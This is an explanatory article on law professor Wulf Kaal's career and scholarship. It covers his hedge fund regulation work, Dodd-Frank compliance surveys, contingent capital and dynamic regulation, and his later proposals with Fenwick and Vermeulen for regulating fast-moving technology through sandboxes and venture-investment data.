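# Wulf A. Kaal: a law professor's path from hedge fund regulation to AI governance

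## Who is Wulf Kaal, and how did his career run?

Wulf A. Kaal is a professor at the University of St. Thomas law school in Minneapolis. He studied in Germany, the United States and Britain. He first specialised in hedge fund regulation, then moved to blockchain organisations and later to AI. The university describes him in its current profile as a scholar and "system designer" of governance for AI and for autonomous agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act through tools or accounts.

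A few terms recur in his work. A hedge fund is a lightly regulated investment fund open to institutions and wealthy investors; US law groups it with other "private funds". A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no party can alter it alone. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions and holds funds through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out agreed steps automatically.

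Unlike the current profile, an older ECGI page, *Professor Wulf Kaal*, introduced him as a leading expert on hedge fund regulation in the United States and the European Union. The page dates from his years as an associate professor.

### Study and the doctorate

Kaal studied social science, economics and law at Humboldt University in Berlin and at the University of Liverpool between 1994 and 2002, according to Peter Lang's author's note for his published thesis, *Hedge Fund Regulation by Banking Supervision* (2006). His *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) says he was a visiting scholar at the University of Illinois in 2000 and took an LL.M. there in 2003 (a master's degree in law, which many foreign-trained lawyers take) and a J.D., the standard American professional law degree, in 2005. In an early essay published by the University of St. Thomas, Kaal contrasted "economics, philosophy and law" in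 Germany with a "complete legal education" in the United States.

Humboldt awarded him a doctorate, also in 2005, but sources differ on which one. Peter Lang's note lists a "Dr. iur.", the doctorate of a German law faculty. Kaal's CV lists a Ph.D., magna cum laude, with a double major in law and economics, and his university also uses "Ph.D." The German National Library's entry for his thesis (2006) confirms a Humboldt dissertation of 2005 and files the book under economics, but gives no degree title. "Dr. iur." is probably the formal name, because the publisher's note dates from about a year after the award and German economists usually receive a different doctorate, the Dr. rer. pol. If so, "Ph.D. in law and economics" is a translation for American readers. It describes the thesis fairly well, since Kaal used economic theory to argue for regulating hedge funds indirectly, through the banks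 that lend to them.

### Kirchner, Painter and the market for company law

The economics came largely through Christian Kirchner (1944–2014), who held doctorates in law and economics, according to EconBiz's *Christian Kirchner*. Humboldt's law faculty appointed him in 1993. A speaker at his memorial at Humboldt University called it a stroke of luck for colleagues that a lawyer took economic methods so seriously. His chair seems to have served both law and economics, since the economics school's page for its professorship, Humboldt University's *New Institutional Economics*, refers visitors to the law faculty.

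New Institutional Economics holds that textbook models of markets leave out too much. People have incomplete information, they reason imperfectly, and making and enforcing a bargain costs money. Legal rules and organisations therefore matter a great deal. Lawmakers are no better informed than anyone else, so they have to learn which rules work, and a rule that works now may stop working when the market changes. Kaal has kept this last idea each time he has changed subjects.

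Kirchner probably supervised Kaal's thesis, but neither the library entry nor the publisher's page names a supervisor. The two men published together in 2005, 2010 and 2012. With Schmidt and Schwartze, Kaal also edited the *Festschrift zu Ehren von Christian Kirchner* (2014), a volume for Kirchner's 70th birthday that became a memorial when he died suddenly in January 2014. Its publisher describes the contributors to the nearly 1,400 pages as friends, companions, students and colleagues, without saying which description applies to whom. Kaal's chapter set dynamic regulation, his term for rules that adjust as new information arrives, within Kirchner's kind of economics.

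The third member of the group was Richard Painter, then a law professor at Illinois and later at Minnesota. *Regulatory Competition in EU Corporate Law after Inspire Art* (Kirchner, Painter and Kaal, 2005) discussed two rulings of the European Court of Justice, Centros and Inspire Art, which required EU member states to recognise companies incorporated in other member states. A business could now choose which state's company law applied to it, and states could compete to supply that law.

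Most people took Delaware as the model. An American company that incorporates there gets both Delaware's statute and Delaware's courts to interpret it. The three authors thought this combination would work badly in Europe, because few foreign managers want to litigate in a language they don't speak, before judges trained in another legal tradition, and because building up a specialist bench is expensive for a small state. They proposed separating the law from the courts. A company would choose one state's corporate law and have its disputes decided elsewhere, preferably by panels of professional arbitrators who specialised in that law. Member states would first have to let companies write arbitration clauses into their charters. The authors also considered letting the local courts of one state apply another state's company law, but found this unattractive.

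### Practice, then teaching

Kaal spent 2005 and 2006 as a banking associate at Cravath, Swaine & Moore, a New York law firm, and 2007 and 2008 in the securities division of Goldman Sachs International in London. He received an M.B.A. in finance from Durham University in 2008. He began teaching as an assistant professor at Mississippi College School of Law (2009–2010), where he also co-directed the Business and Tax Law Center. The University of St. Thomas School of Law hired him in 2011, and he received tenure in March 2013. He was still an associate professor when the Kirchner volume came out in 2014. By the time the school published *Faculty Scholarship and Research* in 2021, he was a full professor and director of its Private Investment Fund Institute.

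### Morrison and the foreign reach of US securities law

His most substantial early work with Painter followed a single Supreme Court case. Australians who had bought shares in National Australia Bank on an Australian exchange sued the bank in New York, alleging that its officers had misled them about an American mortgage subsidiary. For four decades, US courts had decided such cases by asking whether enough of the wrongful conduct, or enough of its effect, took place in the United States. On 24 June 2010 the Court rejected that test and dismissed the suit, ruling 8–0 that US law against securities fraud does not cover investment deals made abroad, according to SCOTUSblog's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank*. Since then, the test has been whether the security is listed on an American exchange or changed hands in the United States.

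Kaal lists himself among the law professors who filed an *amicus* brief, an outsider's submission to the court, in support of the bank. He lists two more briefs in support of Porsche, which hedge funds including Viking Global had sued in New York over its failed attempt to take over Volkswagen in 2008. The judge in the federal case dismissed the suits. As Courthouse News reported, he reasoned that Germany reserves securities fraud cases for its own courts and would not enforce a New York judgment. The funds also lost in Germany, where the highest civil court turned down their appeal for about €1.2 billion in damages, according to the Macau Daily Times' *Porsche wins German top court ruling in funds case* (2016). The other two briefs on Kaal's list, in *Chadbourne & Parke v. Troice* and *Brown v. Calamos*, backed investors rather than defendants.

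In *Forum Competition and Choice of Law Competition in Securities Law After Morrison*, Kaal and Painter (2012) considered what happens to the lawsuits that American courts now refuse. They distinguished two ways that countries compete. In choice of law competition, a country writes securities law that buyers and sellers want to trade under before any dispute exists. Forum competition begins after a dispute arises, when a country opens its courts to whichever lawyers want to sue there. The United States had been engaging in forum competition when it heard "foreign cubed" cases, in which foreign plaintiffs sued foreign defendants over foreign transactions.

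They thought the Netherlands might take over a similar role, and had some cases to point to:

- In *World Online*, the Dutch Supreme Court presumed that investors had relied on a misleading prospectus, which spares each of them from proving it.
- In *Converium*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declared an international settlement binding although none of the defendants, and only a few of the claimants, lived in the country.
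- *Fortis* began in New York, failed there, and started again in Utrecht.

They proposed a different remedy for each kind of competition. When a deal's location is unclear, they wanted courts to apply the law the parties chose, since parties can already manipulate the location to get the law they want. For forum competition, they suggested a treaty to set its outer limits.

Kaal and Painter acknowledged that they had limited data on a few European countries, and the shift they saw as possible has only partly happened. By 2019, four major global securities cases had been settled through the Dutch courts, including Fortis for €1.2 billion. But the Dutch settlement statute gave shareholders no way to sue collectively, which left defendants in a much stronger position than in an American class action. The Morrison ruling also pushed less litigation out of America than many expected. In *The Myth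 of Morrison*, Bartlett, Cain and colleagues (2018) examined 388 securities fraud suits brought against foreign issuers between 2002 and 2017 and found that the ruling had not substantially changed the type of case.

Kaal and Painter argued in the article that repeatedly testing and revising a rule may never produce a stable best one because markets keep changing, and that continued experiment is better than consensus on a fixed rule. This argument matters more for Kaal's later work than the Dutch cases do. In his early essay for the university, he was already planning to develop it into a theory of dynamic regulation for finance.

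### From securities regulation to "Coding for Lawyers"

His teaching shows when the change of interests came. In the early essay he named his classes as international finance, securities regulation, business associations and European law. The visiting posts then give a year-by-year trace:

| Year | Where | Course |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | University of Minnesota | Federal Securities Regulation |
| 2016 | Tilburg University, Netherlands | Private Investment Funds |
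| 2016 | European Business School (EBS), Wiesbaden | Dynamic Regulation in Finance |
| 2017 | Tilburg and EBS | Coding for Lawyers |
| 2019 | Tilburg | Decentralization |
| 2019 | EBS | Blockchain-Based Corporate Governance |

Kaal's November 2024 CV starts its list of his principal courses with Decentralization and Coding for Lawyers, and Securities Regulation has dropped to seventh. The university's current profile doesn't mention Securities Regulation.

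His publications change subject at about the same time. Two of the first blockchain titles on his CV are short 2017 pieces in the *Cayman Financial Review* about private investment funds, so he seems to have come to blockchain through his old subject. That year he also published with Mark Fenwick and Erik Vermeulen on what happens when technology changes faster than the law. AI first appears in a title in 2021, and four titles from 2024 mention it.

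The university says his research program "predates the current wave of agentic AI by over a decade". This is about right for dynamic regulation, since the first articles under that name date from 2013. But it overstates the age of his work on domain-specific reputation, the part that bears most directly on AI agents. Domain-specific reputation is a score that people earn through judged work in one field and that counts only in that field. The earliest paper about it on his CV is from February 2018.

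Kaal still holds the chair he held at the time of that CV, and the University of St. Thomas School of Law's *Media Directory* still lists him for journalists under business and corporate law. The profile, with its emphasis on AI agents, is new. So is an online archive of his work, *Blockchain Governance, DAOs, & the Future of Regulation*, where he has put 121 papers in a form that both people and AI agents can read.

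### Paid advice and expert testimony

Kaal also consults, partly for the industry he writes about. On his CV he lists clients including conglomerates, venture capital funds and startups in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Asia and Europe, whom he advises particularly on "crypto economics". He also advises central banks and private investment funds. The university's newer profile adds the US Department of Justice. It also gives him 25 years of consulting and expert work, which would mean he started in about 2001. According to Peter Lang, he was still a student then, and the posts on his CV begin in 2005.

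Brattle, a consulting firm that supplies economic experts for litigation, lists Kaal as an outside expert on its website. His CV names five matters in which he gave an expert opinion or testimony, including a tax dispute with the Internal Revenue Service and an arbitration in which the crypto investor Pantera brought claims against another, Polychain. He also says he was engaged to give an opinion on "digital asset market evolution" in what he calls a major digital assets arbitration. His 2021 article in the *Journal of Corporation Law* has the same phrase as its title, but he doesn't say whether one grew out of the other.

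He has been an arbitrator for FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, since June 2015. In 2018 he joined the editorial board of the *Journal of the British Blockchain Association* and became an outside reviewer for the *Stanford Journal of Blockchain Law & Policy*. He has published in both journals.

None of this is unusual for a business law professor, and the CV does not link any client's money to a particular paper. But Kaal later proposed governing AI through blockchain-based reputation systems, and companies like those he advises would benefit if the idea caught on. His experience in that market is a reason to take his descriptions of it seriously, but someone without clients there should test his claims about how well the systems work.

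## What did he find about hedge funds, and why did he call for dynamic regulation?

Hedge funds often trade with borrowed money, much of it from large banks. After his 2006 book, Kaal returned to the idea of regulating the funds through those banks in *Hedge Fund Regulation via Basel III*, published as an article in 2011 and a book in 2013. Basel III is the set of international bank capital standards that supervisors agreed on after the 2008 financial crisis.

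### Regulating the lender

Indirect regulation works in four steps:

1. A hedge fund borrows from a prime broker, usually a large bank that also handles its trades.
2. Supervisors make the bank hold capital against the loan. Capital is money from shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A riskier loan needs more of it.
3. Capital is expensive, so the bank charges the fund more, asks for more collateral, or insists on seeing the fund's positions before it lends.
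4. The fund borrows less, or tells its bank more.

Under Kaal's approach, no agency has to register the fund or pursue it offshore. Opponents of regulation made a similar argument to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2003, saying that lenders and prime brokers already kept hedge funds in check. Kaal's approach differs by giving bank supervisors a say in the terms.

*Private Investment Fund Regulation* (Kaal, 2018) sums up a decade of Kaal's own findings and returns to the 1998 failure of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. The fund's losses threatened the banks that had lent to it, which is the damage indirect regulation should prevent. But the fund had borrowed from many banks, and none knew how much it owed the others. Stricter capital rules for each bank do little about that unless someone also tracks the fund's total borrowing.

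The SEC preferred to supervise funds directly. In 2004 it required hedge fund advisers, the firms that run the funds, to register. A federal appeals court struck down the rule as arbitrary in 2006, and most of the advisers who had registered withdrew their registrations. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, made most private fund advisers with at least $150 million under management register and describe their funds on the public Form ADV. They also report their borrowing, trading and credit exposure confidentially on Form PF, so that regulators can look for risks to the whole financial system.

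### What did registration cost?

Fund managers had long argued that supervision would eat into returns. Kaal (2013), in *Hedge Fund Manager Registration Under the Dodd-Frank Act*, asked them what it was actually doing. He narrowed the SEC's list of 12,598 registered advisers to 1,267 American firms that advised private funds, and from May 2012 his team pursued them by fax, telephone and e-mail. Ninety-four replied, a response rate of 7.42%. Their main answers were:

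- Most put the annual cost of the new requirements at $50,000 to $200,000, but a sizeable minority said $200,000 to more than $400,000.
- Most expected to spend under 500 hours a year on them.
- 78% said the requirements had affected their management company's profits, while 76% said investors' returns were unaffected.
- 72% planned no strategic response, and 82% would ignore the rules when deciding how much money to manage.

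Kaal concluded that the industry was adapting well and that managers were bearing most of the cost, at least for now. But there were exceptions, and one adviser told him that starting a hedge fund in New York now took at least $100 million, up from $25–50 million.

The survey can't show whether the 1,173 firms that didn't respond had similar costs. Kaal found that the respondents closely matched the full list in size, legal form and number of clients, though New York firms were underrepresented. The respondents also ran 243 private equity funds and 88 hedge funds, so the study is at least as much about private equity. He collected the answers within three months of the registration date, when many of them could only be forecasts. Kaal acknowledged that the data could not determine the long-term effects.

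The questionnaire probably pushed the cost figures up as well. Its lowest bracket was $50,000 to $100,000, so a firm that spent less had to choose "Other". When Kaal later asked advisers about Form PF alone, most had spent less than $10,000 on their first filing.

In *What Drives Dodd-Frank Act Compliance Cost for Private Funds?* (2016), he next used 94 cost estimates and two datasets to study what makes compliance expensive. Cost was associated with the number of funds an adviser ran, which is plausible because advisers have to fill in a separate section of Form ADV for each fund. Cost per unit was not associated with the adviser's total assets. In a summary of the work, Kaal also warned that small advisers might merge into larger ones, which could increase the systemic risk that the Act was supposed to reduce. His cost result does little to support that warning, because if size makes no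 difference to unit cost, it's unclear why small firms should feel more pressure to merge.

For *The Private Fund Industry Five Years After the Dodd-Frank Act* (2016), Kaal went back to a population of 1,267 advisers by e-mail, and this time 69 answered, about 5.4%. Their main concerns were uncertainty and higher costs, but he judged that the industry was "coping well overall" and that costs were largely manageable, depending on the adviser's size. Because he drew the population from firms registered by March 2012, advisers that had since closed were unlikely to answer, so the survey would tend to overrepresent firms that were coping.

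All these cost figures are managers' own accounts. *The Cost of Private Fund Regulation* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that a better method is to observe what managers do. Advisers earn fees on the assets they manage, so one that deliberately stays just under the $150 million threshold gives up income to avoid the rules. The number of advisers clustered just below the threshold therefore indicates how costly they think compliance is.

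Data on returns are less reassuring than the surveys. With the economists Barbara Luppi and Sandra Paterlini, Kaal examined 887 private funds from January 2010 to August 2014. *Study Finds That Title IV of Dodd-Frank Act Affects Private Fund Industry* reports that the Act reduced fund earnings, but it rejects the industry's explanations of compliance costs and distracted managers. In *Private Fund Performance After the Dodd-Frank Act*, Kaal conceded that missing data had kept them from testing several other explanations. An earlier analysis had found a positive effect that soon disappeared. I would not rely on either result, because the direction of the effect changed between papers and no cause has been established.

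Regulation also has to be judged by its benefits, not only its costs. *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance* (2017) studied the benefits by looking at advisers who had to disclose information but faced no inspections or compliance rules. This made it possible to study disclosure by itself, which Kaal's surveys could not do.

### Contingent capital

While surveying fund managers, Kaal also worked on how banks could rebuild their capital in a crisis. One way is contingent capital, which is debt that turns into shares, or that the bank writes down, when the bank's condition worsens past a set trigger. The trigger can be a capital ratio, a share price, or the price of insuring the bank's debt against default.

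As an illustration, take an invented bank with a trigger at equity of 3% of assets. It loses 4:

| | Before the loss | After the loss | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Deposits | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Convertible debt | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Equity | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The loss leaves equity at 2, about 2.1% of assets, so the debt converts. Its holders become shareholders, and equity returns to 6. The conversion brings in no new money and doesn't recover the 4 the bank lost, but it reduces what the bank owes from 94 to 90 without a bailout, at a time when few investors would buy its new shares.

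Much depends on the trigger, which Kaal and Christoph Henkel discussed in *Contingent Capital with Sequential Triggers* (2012). A single trigger converts all the debt at once, while a sequence of triggers lets it convert in stages. In the illustration, half the debt could convert at 3%, raising equity to 4, and the other half could convert later if losses continued.

### From triggers to dynamic regulation

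Kaal then suggested, in *Dynamic Regulation of the Financial Services Industry* (2013), that the trigger could also warn regulators. The paper starts from what the law professor John Coffee calls the regulatory sine curve, in which supervision tightens after a crash and loosens as markets recover. Banks are few and well organised, while investors are scattered, so in normal times the industry gets its way. A crisis makes it worthwhile for politicians to organise the investors, but public interest soon fades. Lawmakers therefore act too late and in a hurry, when they know little about what went wrong.

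His main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404 made outside auditors vouch for companies' internal controls. Regulators soon softened the auditing standard, and Congress exempted small companies from the requirement in 2010 and many growing ones in 2012. Section 307 requires lawyers to report wrongdoing up the company's chain of command, an idea that came largely from Kaal's co-author Richard Painter. Kaal found no evidence that the SEC had ever charged a lawyer under Section 307.

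He counts such revisions as a drawback of fixed rules, but some of them look more like learning. One study he cites found that the softer auditing standard lowered audit fees without lowering audit quality, which is roughly what an adaptive rule should do.

Dynamic regulation, as Kaal defines it, supplements fixed rules with mechanisms that collect information from individual firms and use it to anticipate trouble. Economists and telecommunications scholars already used the term, and Kaal brought it to financial regulation.

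He explains the aim with two curves. A cosine curve shows the financial cycle, with credit at its height at the top and bank failures at the bottom. A sine curve shows how strict regulation is. It peaks a quarter of a cycle before the cosine curve reaches its lowest point, so regulation would be strictest on the way down, before banks fail. At present, regulation is strictest after they fail. Kaal says the curves are illustrations, not measurements. Real booms also vary in length, so a regulator can't use the curves to decide when to act.

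Contingent capital is supposed to improve the timing in two ways. Managers run the bank more carefully because they want to avoid conversion. If conversion happens anyway, regulators learn that management could not prevent it, and can check whether similar banks need a new rule. Kaal also suggests using two kinds of agreement that let officials see inside a firm: settlements in which prosecutors postpone charges while a company reforms, and the compliance agreements that the US government makes with healthcare companies after misconduct.

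I doubt these tools can produce the early peak. During a credit boom, banks are profitable and their capital looks healthy, so nothing triggers conversion. Conversion comes only after serious losses, and settlements come later still, once somebody has misbehaved. Both may well help regulators spot trouble at the next bank, but they come too late for the boom in which the trouble started.

### McDonnell and Schwarcz

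Brett McDonnell, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was studying the same cycles. He sorted scholars into those who think regulators overreact in both directions, those who mainly fear too much regulation after a crisis, and those who mainly fear too little during a boom. Kaal credits him with remedies that include more independent agencies, compulsory studies, automatic triggers, and "regulatory contrarians", people whose job is to challenge an agency's prevailing view.

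Kaal (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles Via Dynamic Regulation*, replied to McDonnell with his own approach. Their approaches are similar, and both scholars favor automatic triggers. McDonnell's other remedies mostly try to make agencies resist the mood of the moment, whereas Kaal wants agencies to get better information from firms. Agencies need both, because an agency that is afraid to act during a boom will ignore a good warning, and one that is willing to act still needs to know where to look.

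Steven Schwarcz of Duke University had asked when corporate risk-taking becomes excessive, and how far the law should hold managers personally liable for it. In his reply, *Dynamic Regulation to Curtail Excessive Corporate Risk-Taking*, Kaal (2016) challenged the assumption that stable, optimal rules are a necessary and adequate remedy. He argued that this assumption helps to perpetuate excessive risk-taking and financial crises.

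That is a bigger claim than he made in 2013, when he mostly complained that fixed rules arrive late and miss later developments. To support it, he would need to show that executives take more risk because the rules are fixed, and that they would take less under adaptive ones. The claim also leaves open Schwarcz's question about personal liability, since a company's managers may lose nothing by ignoring even an excellent warning system. By this time Kaal was writing about disruptive innovation in general, and he soon applied dynamic regulation to technology.

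His diagnosis has independent support. In *The Deregulation Debate*, Columbia law professor Judge (2018) argued that a financial rule can have quite different effects a few years after its adoption because markets change around it. Lawmakers deal with changes to a rule's text and easily miss changes in its effect, a problem for which Judge saw no easy answer.

### Who sets the triggers, and who can game them?

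In Kaal's account, a bank and its investors negotiate the triggers privately, and conversion does not depend on a regulator's discretion. They can fit the trigger to the bank, but they don't bear the full cost of a banking crisis. The bank's shareholders may prefer a trigger so low that it almost never goes off. If regulators set the level instead, they bring back the lobbying and guesswork that Kaal wanted to avoid.

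Kaal acknowledges in a footnote that both main kinds of trigger have weaknesses. Accounting figures are published too rarely to keep up with a crisis, and managers have some choice about when to report a loss. Share prices move quickly, but traders can manipulate them, and a falling price may start a run on the bank. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, its reported capital was still well above the accounting trigger, and the Swiss regulator ordered the write-down of about 16 billion francs of this debt.

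Information from firms can also be misleading if they tone down what they report. In his 2013 survey, Kaal reported anecdotal evidence that advisers "sanitize" their Forms ADV and PF. He could not verify it, but a system that tightens the rules when firms reveal problems gives them a reason to reveal less.

Kaal accepts that lawmakers choose stable rules for legal certainty, so that people can plan around them, and he wants to keep those rules and add to them. A trigger written into a contract reduces certainty only slightly, since everyone knows the terms in advance. Certainty suffers more when regulators use one bank's conversion to write new rules for other banks, which can't predict what those rules will be. Kaal's five-year survey contains a small example of this problem. He noted that the SEC kept adjusting its rules and forms for private funds, which could clarify the law but also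 create uncertainty and higher costs, the two things that bothered his respondents most.

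## What did he argue with Mark Fenwick and Erik Vermeulen?

From 2016, Kaal applied dynamic regulation to technology in general, often with the law professors Mark Fenwick of Kyushu University in Japan and Erik Vermeulen of Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Unlike bank supervisors, who already know what a bank is, regulators of drones or cryptocurrencies first have to decide what the product is, whether it will last, and whether existing rules already cover it.

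### The co-authors

Fenwick has a Cambridge doctorate in law and works on corporate crime and on how law handles innovation. Kyushu University's *FENWICK MARK*, a staff record updated in June 2026, lists him as a professor in its department of international legal studies. His AI publications include a 2022 chapter on legal personhood, a 2023 article on copyright, and a February 2026 article on digital representations of people. In a 2025 paper on AI agents, he and 19 co-authors called shared accountability for agents' decisions a critical challenge.

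Vermeulen is a professor of business and financial law and directs the International Business Law program, according to Tilburg University's *Erik Vermeulen*. The university also lists legal work for Signify, formerly Philips Lighting, from September 1998 with no end date, and ECGI's *Professor Erik P.M. Vermeulen* describes him as the lighting company's head of governance and a vice-president. At Philips he worked on venture investments, which may explain why venture capital became so important to the joint papers. He is a visiting professor at Kyushu too, according to TIAS's *Prof.mr. Erik Vermeulen*.

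His writing on AI is aimed at a more general audience than Fenwick's. In a 2023 essay on the website Medium, "AI isn't scary. People are", he told readers they have no choice but to welcome artificial general intelligence.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the law that governs it. In *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law's Diminishing Capacity*, Kaal (2016) wrote that innovation is accelerating while agencies are slowing down. Agencies now need more evidence and legal justification before they can issue a rule, and the product may have changed by the time they finish. Legislators are deadlocked, disagree about how to update old statutes, and often act only after a crisis.

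He also objected to fixed, supposedly optimal rules for technology, as he had for finance, because lawmakers usually write such rules only after a problem has appeared.

But there are good reasons to wait. A technology's risks often appear only once many people use it, which the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* calls the "information problem". Regulators who act at the first sign of a new product may write a bad rule, or a rule for something that soon disappears. If they wait too long, though, the technology becomes so entrenched that they can hardly control it. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, and Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, gives the large internet platforms as an example of regulators waiting too long.

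The EU's AI Act almost failed to cover models like ChatGPT. Its drafters had sorted AI systems by purpose, but ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had no single purpose. The European Parliament responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose models, which imposes duties on models above set computing thresholds, whatever their use. *Adaptive Regulation* points out that this worked only because the Act was still a draft.

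Old law sometimes works for new technology. The French DJ David Guetta used AI tools to write a verse in the style of Eminem and to imitate the rapper's voice. *Originality and the Future of Copyright in an Age of Generative AI* (Fenwick and Jurcys, 2023) argues that US copyright law can handle such work with its two existing requirements, a tangible medium and a modest degree of creativity. Both are broad standards, so they may stay useful longer than the detailed product rules Kaal had in mind.

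### Sorting the remedies

Scholars of law and technology had worked on this problem separately from scholars of dynamic regulation, a subject Kaal had taken up in finance. Kaal (2016) brought their work together in *Dynamic Regulation for Innovation*. He evaluated the remedies they had proposed and distinguished the dynamic ones from the rest.

A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, illustrates the distinction. It forces lawmakers to review the law, but its date isn't tied to how quickly the technology is changing. It also doesn't give them new information, which a dynamic remedy would have to supply.

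### "Regulation Tomorrow"

Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen (2017), in *Regulation Tomorrow*, turned this into an argument about how regulators behave:

1. Constant innovation makes it harder to know what to regulate, when, and how.
2. Regulators believe they must either act recklessly, without enough facts, or do nothing.
3. Caution usually wins.
4. The old rules therefore stay in place, and new technologies struggle to reach the market.

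Officials have a reason to be cautious, because they will be criticised for approving a dangerous product, while few people complain about a useful product that never went on sale. Established companies also benefit from the delay, since they already have their licences and know the old rules. Ahern notes that outdated frameworks may favour incumbents, and that uncertainty about how the rules apply makes it more expensive to enter a market.

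The fourth step is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a new product needs permission. A hesitant regulator can keep a medicine off the market indefinitely, but many digital products can launch without permission while regulators hesitate. Ahern's account of cryptocurrency fits this pattern. Before 2017, regulators around the world thought blockchain's use in finance was too immature to regulate. They reconsidered when companies began selling new crypto tokens to the public in large numbers. The regulators' inaction had helped the new technology but left investors exposed.

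Even where rules apply, they rarely stop innovation altogether. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Vigilance in a Changing World*, a review of a book by the scholar Ford, compares innovation to a river that flows around boulders. Ford is more concerned that innovation gradually wears rules out.

Two other sources defend caution. The American Academy of Actuaries says that restricting a technology until experts have vetted it could ease the pacing problem by giving the law time to catch up. AEI's *The Value of Waiting* compares waiting to a financial option, because a regulator who holds off can still act later, with better information. It also counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, so a country can have AI law without an AI statute. It concedes that waiting creates uncertainty for companies.

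Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen wanted lawmaking to become "proactive, dynamic, and responsive". In practice, lawmakers would search data for early signs of change, treat rules as experiments, and let companies test products under supervision.

An experimental rule applies for a limited time or in a limited place. The regulator decides in advance what to measure, then extends, changes or drops the rule. A regulatory sandbox does something similar for one company at a time:

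1. A company applies with a product that existing rules fit badly.
2. The regulator agrees on limits, such as a maximum number of customers and an end date, and may relax some requirements.
3. The company runs the test and reports what happens.
4. The company then seeks full approval, changes the product or gives up, and the regulator learns whether its rules need to change.

Ahern argues that small experiments produce feedback quickly and make failure less harmful to both sides. But the regulator has to choose who gets in. A company inside the sandbox gets official guidance and can show investors that it has a relationship with its regulator, while a competitor outside has neither. If large companies are better at applying, the sandbox will protect incumbents from the competition it was supposed to encourage. Customers in the test may also have weaker protection than other customers, unless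 the company has to tell them so and compensate them for losses.

Frequent revision could also put smaller firms at a disadvantage. In a 2024 article on the fashion industry, Fenwick and two co-authors argued that uncertain and expensive compliance duties fall disproportionately on such firms. A large company can pay a legal department to follow rules that keep changing, but a start-up often can't.

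Small trials are also poor at finding rare disasters. If a product causes a catastrophe once in a million uses, a test with a thousand customers will almost certainly look safe. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) addresses this by recommending separate planning for extreme risks, with adaptive regulation as the default. It also warns that companies may react to a rule by finding ways around it. Both additions would improve the 2017 proposal, especially for AI, where some feared harms are rare and very large.

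### How would investment data guide a regulator?

Kaal and Vermeulen developed the data remedy in *How to Regulate Disruptive Innovation – From Facts to Data* (2017). They use "facts" to mean what investigators know after an event, such as how a product hurt someone. Data are available earlier but are less certain. They used records of more than 77,000 venture capital deals with more than 35,000 American companies from 2005 to 2015.

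Venture capital is money that specialised funds invest in young companies in return for a share of ownership. By one measure, these funds back fewer than 1% of new American companies but nearly half of those that later sell shares on a stock exchange. A regulator who follows their deals can therefore watch a small group of companies that has a large effect. Information about the deals also reflects the judgment of people who have studied the products and risk their clients' money on them.

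Kaal thought that commercial databases such as CB Insights and PitchBook could help predict "the next 'big thing'" and indicate a need for regulation. Regulators could then list technologies to watch, start work on them earlier, and ignore technologies that were unlikely to reach the market.

Drones, used here as an illustration, show how this would work:

- **What to regulate.** A growing number of deals puts drones on the list. The companies that attract money also show what the technology covers, for example whether investors are backing aerial photography, crop surveys or parcel delivery.
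- **When.** A run of early investments suggests that products will reach customers within a few years, so the aviation authority can start collecting evidence before they do.
- **How.** The data offer much less help here. They may show that delivery drones and camera drones need different rules, but a deal's value doesn't tell anyone how high a drone should fly or how close to an airport.

The US rules for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016. Venture funding for drone startups was falling at the time, from $106 million in the second quarter to about $55 million in the third, as Khoury reported in *Venture Capital for Drone Startups Has Plummeted*. A regulator who took the index literally would have concluded that drones were becoming less important just as the new rules made commercial flights easier.

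The data on American deals also left out much of the market. A dataset of US start-ups would not include DJI, the Chinese company that made many of the drones Americans were flying. It would also miss research that large companies fund themselves, which is a serious omission for AI.

Rules can also change the investment that is supposed to guide them. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studied deals from 2014 to 2019, before and after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. American investors made fewer deals in the EU and invested less, especially in newer and data-related ventures. A regulator using Kaal and Vermeulen's method might see the decline as a reason to pay less attention to data companies, even though it was partly a response to regulation.

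More fundamentally, investors look for profit, which is a poor measure of danger. An app that helps offices book meeting rooms could attract far more money than a cheap laboratory technique that makes pathogens easier to produce, and the index would then wrongly rank the app higher. The index is more useful for helping regulators decide where to look. They then need accident reports, insurance claims and technical tests to decide whether anything is wrong.

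Kaal and Vermeulen's claim about timing is easier to defend. Venture funds were already backing cryptocurrency companies before 2017, when most financial regulators still thought the technology was too immature to need their attention. A watchful regulator could have started earlier. But the token sales that got regulators' attention raised much of their money directly from the public, and that money would not have shown up in venture data.

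Kołacz, Quintavalla and Yalnazov give a different answer to the information problem in *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?* They argue that courts are better placed than legislators to deal with technologies whose risks are obvious, because the parties to a lawsuit supply the information for free. Courts can measure harm directly, but someone usually has to suffer it first, which is what Kaal wanted to avoid.

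None of these studies was designed to test the investment-data method, and no published critic seems to have examined it in detail. A fair test would use only deals made up to 2010 to predict which technologies would need new rules by 2015. The method would then have to predict better than a simpler one, such as asking a panel of engineers. Kaal's summary of the work reports no such comparison.

### What have regulators tried since?

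Regulators have adopted sandboxes more widely than they have adopted the use of investment data. British regulators pioneered sandboxes, and *Closing the gap*, a British report on regulation and innovation, says Britain could use them more. Ahern names Australia, Canada, Estonia, Finland and Singapore as pioneers of the broader effort to prepare for technologies before they arrive. But she finds that many governments that claim to be agile are still at an early stage.

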